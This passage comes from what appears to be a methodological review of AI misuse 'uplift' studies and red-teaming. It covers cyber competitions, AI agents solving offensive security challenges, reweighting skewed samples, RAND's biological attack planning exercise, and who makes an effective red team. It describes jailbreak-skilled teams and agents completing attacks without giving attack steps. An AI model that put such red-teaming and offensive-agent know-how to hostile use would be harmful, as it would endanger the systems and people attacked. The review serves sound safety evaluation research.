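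A hacking competition in November 2025 produced a much larger set of results. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that didn't. The table shows how the AI teams' advantage changed with rank.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
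| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

Lower-ranked teams seem to gain more in solve rates, a pattern that resembles skill levelling, but the best teams gain more by the other measure. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same competition. Sources also disagree about whether AI teams were faster. Hack The Box used median times and found that they were faster across all ranks, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that they were slightly slower on average.

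The competition is poor evidence about uplift. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or committed from the start. Hack The Box also sorted teams by their final ranking, which AI could have affected. A weak team with an excellent agent might have finished in the top 5% and counted as "elite".

The solve-rate ratio also falls partly because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the best human-only teams solve 60%, an AI team's solve rate can be at most 1.67 times theirs. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, and its recommendations include more spending on training.

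### When the AI does most of the work

All of these comparisons assume that a person is attempting a task with an AI's help. By 2026, an AI agent could do whole tasks that RAND's participants had failed to complete. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the challenges from the earlier trial. They used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write and run code on a user's computer, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models.

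The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the original trial, people had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues wrote simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and otherwise stepped in only when a process got stuck.

This result matters more than the 18-point and 5-point uplifts because it suggests that the outcome no longer depends much on the user. When the AI only gave advice, participants had to understand it, carry it out and work out what had gone wrong. An agent does all three itself, which leaves few opportunities for an expert's judgement to help or for a novice to make a mistake.

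In an invented example, 5% of novices and 40% of technical users can complete an attack without AI, and 95% of each group can with an agent. Novices gain 90 percentage points and technical users gain 55. Because both groups reach the same level, novices gain 35 points more only because they started 35 points lower.

In such a case, who is in the AI arm matters little, as long as they can start the agent and leave it to work. Who is in the control arm matters as much as before, because their ability still determines the size of the uplift. A trial with too many technical participants in both arms would measure the aided success rate correctly but underestimate how much AI helps novices.

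The retest, however, was a demonstration by researchers, with no control arm or novice participants. Sperisen and colleagues knew the challenges, could recognise when a process was stuck, and already had the software working. They believe that anyone who can install Claude Code could have obtained the same results, and note that a chatbot can help with the installation. This is plausible, but they did not test it. At least one success also did not start from scratch, because the agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

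The challenges also left out parts of an attack where skill may still matter. Nobody was trying to detect the attacker or shut them out. An experienced operator facing active defenders might recognise a trap or know when to stop. Defenders can use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include them, although this would make the tests more expensive and the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Because the goals were fixed, the challenges also didn't test how well the user could choose a worthwhile target or decide what to do after breaking in.

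In biology, an agent can do the planning but not the manual work, at least for someone without an automated laboratory. Hong and colleagues' novices had trouble with both. Better models should lead to fewer of the wrong sequences and materials that held them back, and the next comparable trial may well find a larger uplift. But the protocols that Anthropic's agents wrote in April each still contained three to five critical failures. An expert might find and fix some of these before starting, while a novice might not notice them until the experiment failed.

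## Can results from a skewed sample be applied to threat actors?

Researchers can still learn something about threat actors from a study of very different people. If they know how much AI helped each kind of participant, they can weight each result by the share of threat actors they expect to be of that kind. Medical researchers use this method, called reweighting, to estimate how well a treatment would work for patients unlike those in a trial.

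Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, applied the method to a 1996 trial of 1,156 American adults with HIV. Half received a highly active combination of drugs and half a largely ineffective one. To estimate how much the better drugs would have helped people infected in the United States in 2006, Cole and Stuart gave more weight to the kinds of people who were scarce in the trial. They relied on estimates of the 2006 group's make-up from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. After this adjustment, the estimated benefit was 12% smaller than in the trial.

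*Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* finds the weights with a statistical model that estimates each person's "sampling score", their chance of being in the trial. A participant with a one-in-four chance of taking part counts as four people, and one with a one-in-two chance counts as two.

### The calculation

With a few skill groups, the arithmetic is simple. Multiply each group's share of the target population by that group's uplift, and add up the results:

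Target uplift = (share₁ × uplift₁) + (share₂ × uplift₂) + …

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a general version:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among participants of type z when researchers assign them condition x, and P\*(z) is that type's share of the target population. To estimate uplift, researchers would make this calculation for the AI arm and the control arm, then subtract the control result from the AI result.

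The sample in the next example has the same mix of academic fields as Hong and colleagues' trial, with "humanities" covering everything outside science and engineering. The other figures are invented.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of target population | Uplift if AI replaces training | Uplift if AI rewards training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50% | 10% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Other science | 32% | 20% | 8 points | 8 points |
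| Humanities | 18% | 70% | 12 points | 4 points |

If AI helps the least trained people most, the sample's uplift is (0.50 × 4) + (0.32 × 8) + (0.18 × 12), or 6.7 points, and the target population's is (0.10 × 4) + (0.20 × 8) + (0.70 × 12), or 10.4 points. If AI helps the most trained people most, the sample's uplift is 9.3 points and the target population's is 5.6. The educated sample therefore understates the target population's uplift by 3.7 points in the first case and overstates it by the same amount in the second.

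With only two groups, the error is the difference between the trained group's share of the sample and its share of the target, multiplied by the difference in uplift between trained and untrained people. In the earlier example of posters in a science building, the error was 0.7 × 25, or 17.5 points. It would have been the same size in the opposite direction if untrained people had gained 25 points more than trained people.

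There is no standard way to correct results from an educated sample. The direction of the bias depends on whether educated users or beginners gain more from the model, and the evidence on that is mixed. The direction may also differ between tasks in the same trial. An educated sample probably understates uplift on tasks where beginners can follow the model's instructions, and overstates it on tasks where users have to catch the model's mistakes.

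### Success rates and ratios

Uplift is only one of the numbers that a skewed sample can distort. Suppose AI replaces training, and the groups have these success rates:

| People | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40% | 44% | 4 |
| Other science | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| Humanities | 5% | 17% | 12 |
| Whole sample | 27.3% | 34.0% | 6.7 |
| Target population | 11.5% | 21.9% | 10.4 |

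The sample understates how much AI would help the target population but overstates how capable that population would be with AI. Readers would therefore worry too little about AI's contribution and too much about how many people could do the task with its help.

A ratio measured in the sample can mislead when applied to a different population. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) mentions an older approach that assumed a treatment's relative effect was the same everywhere. In this example, the sample's ratio is 1.25 (34.0 / 27.3). Applying it to the target population's unaided success rate of 11.5% gives 14.3% with AI, an uplift of 2.8 points instead of 10.4.

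Researchers should reweight the groups' success rates before calculating the ratio, because averaging the groups' own ratios also gives the wrong answer. Those ratios are 1.1, 1.4 and 3.4, and weighting them by the groups' shares of the target population gives 2.77, although the true ratio is 1.90. The humanities group's ratio is large because so few of its members succeed without AI.

### The price in precision

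Reweighting relies heavily on the people who are scarce in the sample. In a trial of 153 people with the mix above, about 28 would come from the humanities, or 14 in each arm, and they would supply 70% of the final estimate.

If about half of the participants in every group succeed, the 95% confidence interval extends about 16 percentage points either side of the ordinary uplift estimate and about 27 points either side of the reweighted one. The reweighted estimate is only as precise as one from a trial of 53 people with the right mix.

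Correcting the bias in a small trial may therefore make the estimate less accurate. In this example, the ordinary estimate is biased by 3.7 points and has a typical total error, from bias and chance combined, of about 9 points. The reweighted estimate has no bias if the assumptions hold, but its typical total error is about 14 points. In a trial ten times as large, the reweighted estimate would have the smaller error, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias.

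An HIV trial in Zambia and South Africa illustrates the difficulty. It tested whether offering testing and treatment to whole communities would prevent infections. In one arm, the intervention unexpectedly seemed to raise the risk of infection by 0.10 percentage points. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* reweighted the results to represent adults aged 18 to 44 in the trial's provinces, and the intervention then seemed to lower the risk by 0.34 percentage points. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the change of direction may mean little. The paper also gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out, which is useful for any long laboratory trial that loses volunteers.

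### What researchers have to assume

Webster-Clark and colleagues set out the conditions for applying a sound trial's result to people outside it.

One condition is that the study includes every kind of person who matters in the target population. If that population includes self-taught hobbyists and the study doesn't, there is no measured uplift for hobbyists to put into the formula. The study can include people the target population lacks, such as professors of virology, since their weight would be zero.

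Researchers must also have measured the important effect modifiers, which are the traits that change how much AI helps someone. Participants and threat actors who share those traits must respond to AI in the same way on average. If participants and threat actors with the same degree differ in persistence, and persistence changes uplift, matching the two populations by degree won't be enough.

Researchers need this information about both populations. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* therefore urges those who run trials to collect it from participants. Without such records, nobody outside the team can reweight a trial's results, as is the case with the Los Alamos pilot.

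Applying a study's results to threat actors also requires that taking part doesn't itself change the result, and that threat actors have the same help as participants. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants were given a four-hour course in using AI and models with safeguards switched off. Reweighting the participants by education would estimate the uplift for threat actors who had taken a similar course and used models with the same safeguards switched off.

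Trying to meet these conditions by measuring every characteristic can leave too few people in each group. Three levels of training, three of AI literacy and two each of persistence and isolation make 36 combinations. A trial of 153 people would have about two people per arm in each combination, and in practice some combinations would be empty. Webster-Clark and colleagues note that, for uplift in percentage points, researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that both change the uplift and are distributed differently in the two populations.

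Researchers can also fit a model that predicts success from participants' characteristics, then use it to predict results for the target population. This lets them estimate results for combinations of characteristics that no participant had, but those estimates depend on the model being right about people it has no data on. "Doubly robust" methods combine such a model with weights and are unbiased if either the model or the weights are correct, but they don't correct for effect modifiers that weren't measured.

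Even with good records, the categories may not match. Webster-Clark and colleagues tried to apply the results of a breast cancer trial of 3,871 women to 46,739 more recent patients in a national registry. The status of a tumour marker called HER2 was unknown for 53% of the trial's patients but only 10% of those in the registry, so they had to combine "negative" and "unknown" into one category. The two populations also differed so much in age and HER2 status that weighting could not balance every other characteristic.

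### A degree may stand for something else

Pearl and Bareinboim show why matching people on a convenient label can fail. In their example, researchers want to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If age changes the effect, and people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can reweight the results by age.

Now suppose the researchers have recorded language skill instead of age. Skill correlates with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers learn language earlier and both cities have the same mix of ages, no adjustment is needed, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If skill differs because the cities differ in age, some adjustment is needed. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why the populations differ.

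Degree subject could play the same part in an uplift study. Suppose practical skill determines uplift, with skilled people gaining 4 points and unskilled people 14. If 20% of the humanities graduates in the study have practical skill from a hobby, the group gains 12 points on average. Threat actors with humanities degrees might be more likely to have practised, because they want to carry out an attack. If 60% of them have the skill, their average gain is (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 14), or 8 points.

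With the target shares used above and the other groups unchanged, the correct uplift is then 7.6 points, but reweighting by degree still gives 10.4. The unweighted sample average of 6.7 is closer, even though the reweighted sample seems to match the target.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". For example, a list of ways in which students differ from terrorists is easy to write and hard to dispute. But anyone who uses a figure reweighted by degree subject is assuming that degree subject captures every difference that matters, and that assumption is much easier to attack.

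### When nobody knows the mix of threat actors

Cole and Stuart had official estimates of their target population. Nobody has a comparable count of threat actors, and records of past attackers are a poor sample of future ones, so shares such as 10%, 20% and 70% can only be guesses.

Even when the mix of groups among threat actors is unknown, their weighted average uplift must lie between the smallest and largest group uplifts, provided that each group's uplift carries over to threat actors and no group is missing. If the groups gain 4, 8 and 12 points, for example, any mixture of them gains between 4 and 12 on average. A cautious reader can use the largest group uplift instead of guessing the mix, although the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

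Researchers can do something similar when they have data on a characteristic for the study sample but not for the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* recommends trying a range of plausible values. Suppose people with good AI literacy gain 16 points, others gain 4, and the sample is evenly split, so the average is 10. If between 20% and 60% of threat actors have good AI literacy, their average uplift is between 6.4 and 11.2 points. A reader who thinks the share is 80% can use the same calculation to get 13.6 points.

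### When a group is missing

The range is much wider when the study has left out a whole group. Suppose nobody sampled a group that makes up 20% of the target population, and the other 80% gains 6 points. The sampled people contribute 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 points, to the overall uplift. If AI doesn't help the missing group at all, the overall uplift is 4.8 points. If everyone in that group would fail without AI and succeed with it, the group gains 100 points, which adds 20 points and brings the overall uplift to 24.8.

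| Share of target population missing | Lowest possible uplift | Highest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 20% | 4.8 points | 24.8 points |
| 50% | 3 points | 53 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 100 points |

These limits assume that AI never makes people less likely to succeed, which isn't guaranteed. The experienced developers in METR's first trial, for example, took longer with AI. If AI could turn every success in the missing 20% into a failure, the lower limit would fall from 4.8 to −15.2 points.

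A larger study of the same kinds of people would not narrow the range, because it would still leave out the missing 20%. Medical trials have this problem too. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites research finding that the entry rules of HIV trials would have excluded 28% to 68% of the women with HIV in one large cohort.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If 30% of the missing group would succeed without AI, the group can't gain more than 70 percentage points, and the upper limit falls from 24.8 to 18.8. If specialists are confident that the group would gain no more than 20 points, the limit falls to 8.8. The 8.8 figure depends entirely on the specialists' judgement, so a report should give it alongside the wider range.

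Working backwards from a decision can also help. Suppose a company would add protections if the overall uplift reached 10 points. With 4.8 points already accounted for, the missing fifth would have to supply the other 5.2, which means a gain of 26 points within that group. Specialists may find it easier to judge whether 26 points is plausible than to estimate the group's uplift from scratch.

### Malicious motive

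Every threat actor has a malicious motive, which ordinary participants are not supposed to have. If motive changes uplift, the missing share is therefore 100%, and the limits in the last row of the table apply. Reweighting by education or AI literacy cannot narrow these limits, because the sample contains nobody with a malicious motive.

Such studies still have some value, since nobody seriously believes that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, but any narrower conclusion depends on an assumption about motive. The simplest assumption is that motive doesn't matter once people have the same skills and resources. That is plausible when a study measures whether a model's instructions are correct, but less plausible when it measures how long someone persists or what risks they accept.

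A more careful approach is to identify how motive might affect the result and study each of those effects directly. Suppose motive matters only because it leads threat actors to spend longer on a task. Researchers could recruit people with no intent to harm anyone and randomly assign some of them one session and others ten. If uplift is 4 points with one session and 9 with ten, then 9 is the better estimate for a persistent threat actor.

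Threat actors may also differ from volunteers in how they behave. They might refuse to ask for help for fear of exposure, or accept a dangerous shortcut that a volunteer would reject. Researchers can sometimes study these differences separately, such as by restricting whom participants may contact. But random assignment can't show that they have found every difference, so they also need knowledge of how attackers behave.

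Results from a skewed sample are better evidence of whether AI helps threat actors than of how much it helps them. If AI helps undergraduates, technicians and self-taught hobbyists, both with one session and with ten, it would be surprising if it hindered threat actors. It would be less surprising if they gained twice or half as much as the participants. But deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict usually requires some idea of how much it helps.

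### How well students have represented other people

For decades, scientists have argued about using students as research participants, mostly in studies of topics less sensitive than weapons. These studies can't show how terrorists would use AI, but they help show when participants chosen for convenience give misleading results.

Students can perform better or worse than other people, and a treatment can change their performance by a different amount. If only the first is true, a study of students can still estimate the treatment's effect on other people well, but the students' scores are a poor guide to other people's scores.

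*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) gathers evidence that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are often unusual. In one illusion it discusses, arrowheads make two equal lines look different in length. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly affected. Testing more American undergraduates would not have revealed this difference.

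Most of their examples compare societies, however, so an American student may still be a reasonable stand-in for an American of the same age who isn't a student. Their evidence gives more reason to doubt that a result from Boston applies to a threat actor who grew up elsewhere, learned different practical skills and uses AI in another language.

In *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (2001), Robert Peterson compared students with other adults more directly, using 30 earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They covered 65 behavioural or psychological relationships and more than 350,000 people. According to a cover story published by the Association for Psychological Science, nearly one in five relationships had a different direction among students than among other adults, and another 29% differed in size by a factor of two or more.

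Some of these differences probably had other causes. The students and the adults were usually in different experiments, which may have used different methods. Estimates of small effects can also differ in sign by chance. If the true effect is the same in two groups and equal to one standard error, the two estimates will have opposite signs about 27% of the time.

Peterson also found that students' responses were slightly more alike than other adults', which can distort comparisons. Researchers often standardise an effect by dividing the average gain by the standard deviation. If a treatment adds one point in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1.8 among students and 2 among other adults, the standardised effects are 0.56 and 0.50, so students seem to benefit more even though the gain is the same.

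Even allowing for this, Peterson's results are a reason not to assume, without evidence, that an effect will be the same size in other people as in students. The direction of the effect was more consistent, matching in about four out of five cases.

### A defence of student samples

Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, argue that using students does not automatically weaken a study's external validity. If a treatment has the same effect on everyone, a student sample will show it as well as any other. If the effect depends on some characteristic, students can still be useful as long as they vary in that characteristic. In simulations, they found relatively few conditions in which student samples cause problems.

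The main danger comes when the important characteristic hardly varies among students. Suppose AI helps people with practical experience more, and only 2% of a sample of 200 have any. Those 4 people, 2 per arm, are far too few to estimate their uplift. If 20% have experience, the sample includes 40 such people, and the standard error of their estimated uplift is about a third as large. The average for the whole sample may be equally precise in both cases, so readers can't spot the problem from the main result.

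Druckman and Kam think critics of student samples should have to name the characteristic that makes students misleading. This is a fair demand in political science, where students vary widely in their opinions and party loyalties. Critics of misuse studies can easily name several, since training, AI literacy and persistence could all change uplift. Researchers often deliberately choose participants with similar training, and those participants don't vary in malicious motive.

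Their argument still helps answer the objection that the participants were only students. That fact alone doesn't identify an error. A critic also has to explain which difference between students and threat actors matters, and whether it would raise or lower uplift.

### Students and professional programmers

Software engineering is closer to misuse research, because participants perform technical tasks and their skill affects the results. *Are Students Representatives of Professionals in Software Engineering Experiments?* (Salman, Misirli and Juristo, 2015) compared the code that students and professionals wrote in two experiments. Participants worked in their usual way and also used test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it.

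When both groups used their normal approach, professionals wrote longer but less complex pieces of code than students. The two groups wrote similar code when they used test-driven development, which was new to both. Students therefore seemed to represent professionals best when neither group had practised the technique.

If the students' and professionals' code differed before they used the new technique and was similar when they used it, the technique must have changed one group's code more than the other's, at least on those measures. A similar result in an AI trial would mean that students with AI could represent professionals with AI, but that the two groups' uplift would differ. The evidence is limited because the students worked at a university and the professionals at a company.

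Research on password security shows the opposite pattern. In a series of studies, Naiakshina and colleagues asked people to write the part of a website that stores users' passwords. They told some participants to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others. None of the computer science students in the second group stored the passwords securely. Students often said they would have been more careful if they had been working for a company.

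The researchers then hired freelance programmers for a similar job. The freelancers made many of the same mistakes as the students, and they too generally ignored security unless the researchers asked for it. The students had thought they would behave differently in a real job, so this is useful evidence about motive, though only about the ordinary motive of working for a paying client.

In *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020), Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the study with programmers employed by German companies. These programmers did better than both students and freelancers, so the student results were a poor guide to how secure a company programmer's work would be. But asking for security made a significant difference in every group, so the student results were right that the instruction helped.

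That doesn't show it helped every group equally. An instruction also differs from an AI system because it reminds people to use knowledge they have or can look up, while an AI may supply the knowledge or do the work.

| Comparison | Did the levels match? | Did the treatment effects match? |
|---|---|---|
| Students and professionals, familiar and new programming methods | Broadly, with the new method; less well with the familiar one | Probably not on every measure |
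| Students and freelancers, password storage | Broadly | Same direction |
| Students and company programmers, password storage | No, company programmers did better | Same direction, but not necessarily the same size |
| Students and other adults, 65 relationships | Not the main comparison | Nearly half differed substantially in direction or size |

Researchers in the field disagree about what to conclude. Falessi, Juristo and colleagues discussed the subject with other specialists and then surveyed them for *Empirical software engineering experts on the use of students and professionals in experiments* (2018). They argue that neither students nor professionals are better participants in every case, though the specialists they surveyed were generally less convinced that using professionals has drawbacks. The study collected opinions and didn't measure how often students give the wrong answer.

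Falessi and colleagues also suggest describing participants by whether their experience is real, relevant and recent. A manager who last wrote code ten years ago is a professional, but a final-year student may better represent a working programmer. In a biological study, someone who spent last summer in a laboratory might resemble a partly trained threat actor more closely than a biologist with a doctorate who has only worked at a computer. Groups based on such experience would also be more useful in the reweighting formula than groups based on degrees, because experience is closer to the skills that could change uplift.

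## Does it matter who does the red-teaming?

A red team mostly produces a list of failures. Researchers can reweight an average if they know what kinds of people it came from, but they can't use reweighting to add failures that nobody on the team found.

To report a dangerous answer, a red-teamer has to ask the right question, get the model to answer it, and recognise that the answer is dangerous. Suppose a biologist has an 80% chance of asking the right question, a 30% chance of getting a full answer and a 90% chance of recognising the danger. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 22%. Someone who is very good with AI but knows no biology might have chances of 10%, 80% and 20%, or less than 2% overall. If they work together and each takes the steps they are better at, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%.

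### RAND's biological planning exercise

RAND put together mixed teams of this kind in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the exercise, in which researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. They worked in 12 three-person teams, called red cells. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models.

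The cells worked on four scenarios, whose attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. RAND assigned this access at random, so the exercise was also a small uplift study. Cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan, and did no laboratory work.

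Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores. A plan that scored 9 on one and 4 on the other would get 6, below the ordinary average of 6.5.

Red cells with AI averaged 3.30 for viability and those without it averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). A rough calculation from the reported test statistic shows that the data are compatible with anything from AI lowering the score by 1.2 points to raising it by 0.8. Mouton and colleagues say detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many cells. That seems optimistic, since the same test statistic implies that a difference of that size would need about 16 times as many cells just to reach significance.

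RAND also gave AI access to three less balanced cells in the third scenario. The two crimson cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The black cell's members were skilled at using language models and getting around their refusals, but had no background in biology or operations.

| Cell in the third scenario | Access | Viability score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Internet only | 3.57 |
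| Red | Internet and model A | 2.37 |
| Red | Internet and model B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| Crimson | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
| Black | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

The black cell scored highest of the 15 cells, and the two crimson cells came last and third from last. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to affect its score more than access to AI did. That is plausible, but one black cell and two crimson cells are too few to establish it. Even red cells composed in the same way and working on the same scenario differed by 0.9 to 1.9 points when they had different models.

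The black cell's score may also be too high. The cell started late, and only four experts assessed its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off would leave the score at about 4.7, still the best in its scenario. The lowest viability score, 1.25 for a crimson cell, should be 1.94 based on the report's scores of 3.00 for that cell's biology and 1.25 for its operations. The cell would still have come last.

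The members' backgrounds were a poor guide to what they did well. The crimson cell that scored 1.25 for operations had operational experience, while the black cell had none and got the highest operational score, 5.00. After reading the black cell's chat logs and talking to its members, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biological score mainly to careful reading of published research rather than to skill with AI.

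These three cells can't show how much AI helps people with their backgrounds, because RAND ran no crimson or black cells without AI. The crimson cells might have done even worse with the internet alone. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that the red cells may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, so the study could have missed a real danger posed by the models. Walsh argued at the time that policymakers should treat the findings as a guide to designing better studies rather than as conclusive. The scores now have only historical interest because the models are so old.

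### Crowdworkers, the public and specialists

Larger red teams have often relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models, collected from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Anthropic asked them to make the AI "behave badly" and largely let them choose the topic. Of the 115 who completed a survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. Anthropic didn't know what subject expertise the crowdworkers had.

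About 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, while everyone else made fewer than 30 each. A very large collection of attacks can therefore mostly reflect what a few dozen people thought to try.

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacker convention, attacked models from eight companies or laboratories in a three-day public contest. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared conversations from that contest with conversations by Anthropic's crowdworkers and by their own 225 paid red-teamers. They also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 themes, four of which appear below.

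| Theme | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON public | STAR's red-teamers | Users' flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |

The groups tried different things, but not necessarily because they were different kinds of people, since they also attacked different models under different instructions. STAR's red-teamers, for example, often tested for gender and race bias because they were instructed to. The flagged conversations don't show how people misuse models either, since most of these users were probably just unhappy with an answer.

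Changing only a red team's instructions can change its results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions and had it make 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm either very broadly or very specifically than when the description fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of attacks, and less often when they included definitions of harm. The effects might be larger or smaller for human red-teamers.

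Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods. The expertise required of participants ranged from none to a professional licence, but their own experiment didn't vary expertise. None of these studies gave crowdworkers, students and specialists the same model and the same instructions, which a fair comparison would require.

Recent interviews suggest that red-teamers often have similar training or little experience. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, all with a background in computer science, 15 of whom were PhD students. Academics had helped create 73 of the 107 red-teaming datasets and code collections the paper identified. The interviewees probably overrepresent academics, though, because only 3 of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part.

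Company teams can be more varied. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, including outsourced testers, engineers and product managers. More than half had done red-teaming for less than a year. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that companies increasingly involve policy analysts and subject specialists, who may know little about how to attack a model. They may know which questions matter but fail to get an answer, while computer science students may be able to get answers but not know which questions matter.

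### Who recognises an answer as harmful

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether a person's background affects what they count as harmful. They asked people to judge conversations in which a red-teamer had tried to get the model to make hateful or stereotyped statements about a particular group. Members of that group said the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases. For other people, the paper's text gives 30% but a table gives 39%. The higher figure is more likely to be correct, because the table also gives 41% for each of the two rules separately.

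The difference was clearest for hate speech, which members of the group identified in 50% of cases and others in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Weidinger and colleagues also expected people to be better at attacking a model when the subject was their own group, because they would know the common insults and stereotypes. The results didn't clearly support this. Red-teamers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts targeting their own group and 29% of attempts targeting another group. Detailed instructions may have given outsiders some of the knowledge they lacked. In this study, background had a clearer effect on what people recognised than on what they could get the model to do.

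Technical training is the relevant background for red-teaming biological or cyber misuse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people without it may be unable to judge how dangerous a technical answer is, and may react to the wording instead. In its analysis, some requests with the same meaning but different wording received harm ratings 100 points apart. A red team without specialists could therefore mistake a frightening but useless answer for a serious failure and miss a dangerous answer that sounds dull.

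### Why a success rate is not a rate of misuse

A red team's reported success rate also depends on what is judged harmful. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that face stereotyping made 82 attempts to get harmful answers. Of these, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate was 63%, but it would be 80% if the ambiguous attempts counted as successes.

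Suppose specialists succeed in 60% of their attempts to misuse a model and members of the public in 10%. If specialists make 80 of a red team's 100 attempts, about 50 attempts will succeed (48 + 2). If specialists make only 20 of them, about 20 will succeed (12 + 8). The success rate falls from 50% to 20% although the model hasn't changed, and neither rate estimates how often people misuse the model.

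Now suppose the model has a million real conversations a week, and one in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. Of those 100 attempts, 10 would succeed if the people making them were like the public, and 60 if they were like the specialists. Successful misuse would therefore make up between 0.001% and 0.006% of all conversations. To estimate this share, the company needs to know how many people attempt misuse and how skilled they are, and it can't learn either from the red team's success rate.

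A successful red-teaming attempt shows only that the model gave a harmful answer. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-teaming exercises usually end there, so they don't show whether the user could have done anything with the answer.

### Do professional red-teamers resemble attackers?

Companies could avoid some of these problems by hiring professional red-teamers, who are paid to break into computer systems with the owners' permission. The most detailed evidence on how well these professionals represent attackers comes from *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), which did not involve AI. In it, 132 professional red-teamers attacked a simulated computer network over two days. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys, which imitate real computers, and whether participants knew there might be decoys.

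Ferguson-Walter and colleagues chose professional red-teamers because students lack the experience and mindset of sophisticated attackers, and because researchers know too little about people recruited over the internet. Decoys on a public network would attract real attackers, but researchers couldn't control the conditions or interview the attackers afterwards. They therefore described professional red-teamers as the closest group to malicious attackers that scientists could test. According to *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019), a paper on the study's lessons, hacking contests were not a good enough substitute because they rarely measure how people think or behave.

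The researchers also gave the participants personality and reasoning tests and compared the results with existing data on other people. The participants were less indecisive than a group of undergraduates, but did not differ significantly from other groups of students in abstract reasoning or working memory. Compared with more than 130,000 internet users, they were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic.

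No criminals or state hackers took these tests, so the results show how professionals differ from other people, not how closely they resemble attackers. The high score for agreeableness is a reason for caution, because the researchers describe that trait as a tendency towards trust and compliance. This tendency would be useful in a job where people have to stay within agreed limits, but an attacker has no such limits and may try things a professional would rule out.

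The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Most participants normally worked in groups of two or three for a week or two, but here each worked alone, had one day per network and could not use proprietary tools. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues wrote that it was "unknown at this time" how far the results would apply to other people who carry out cyberattacks.

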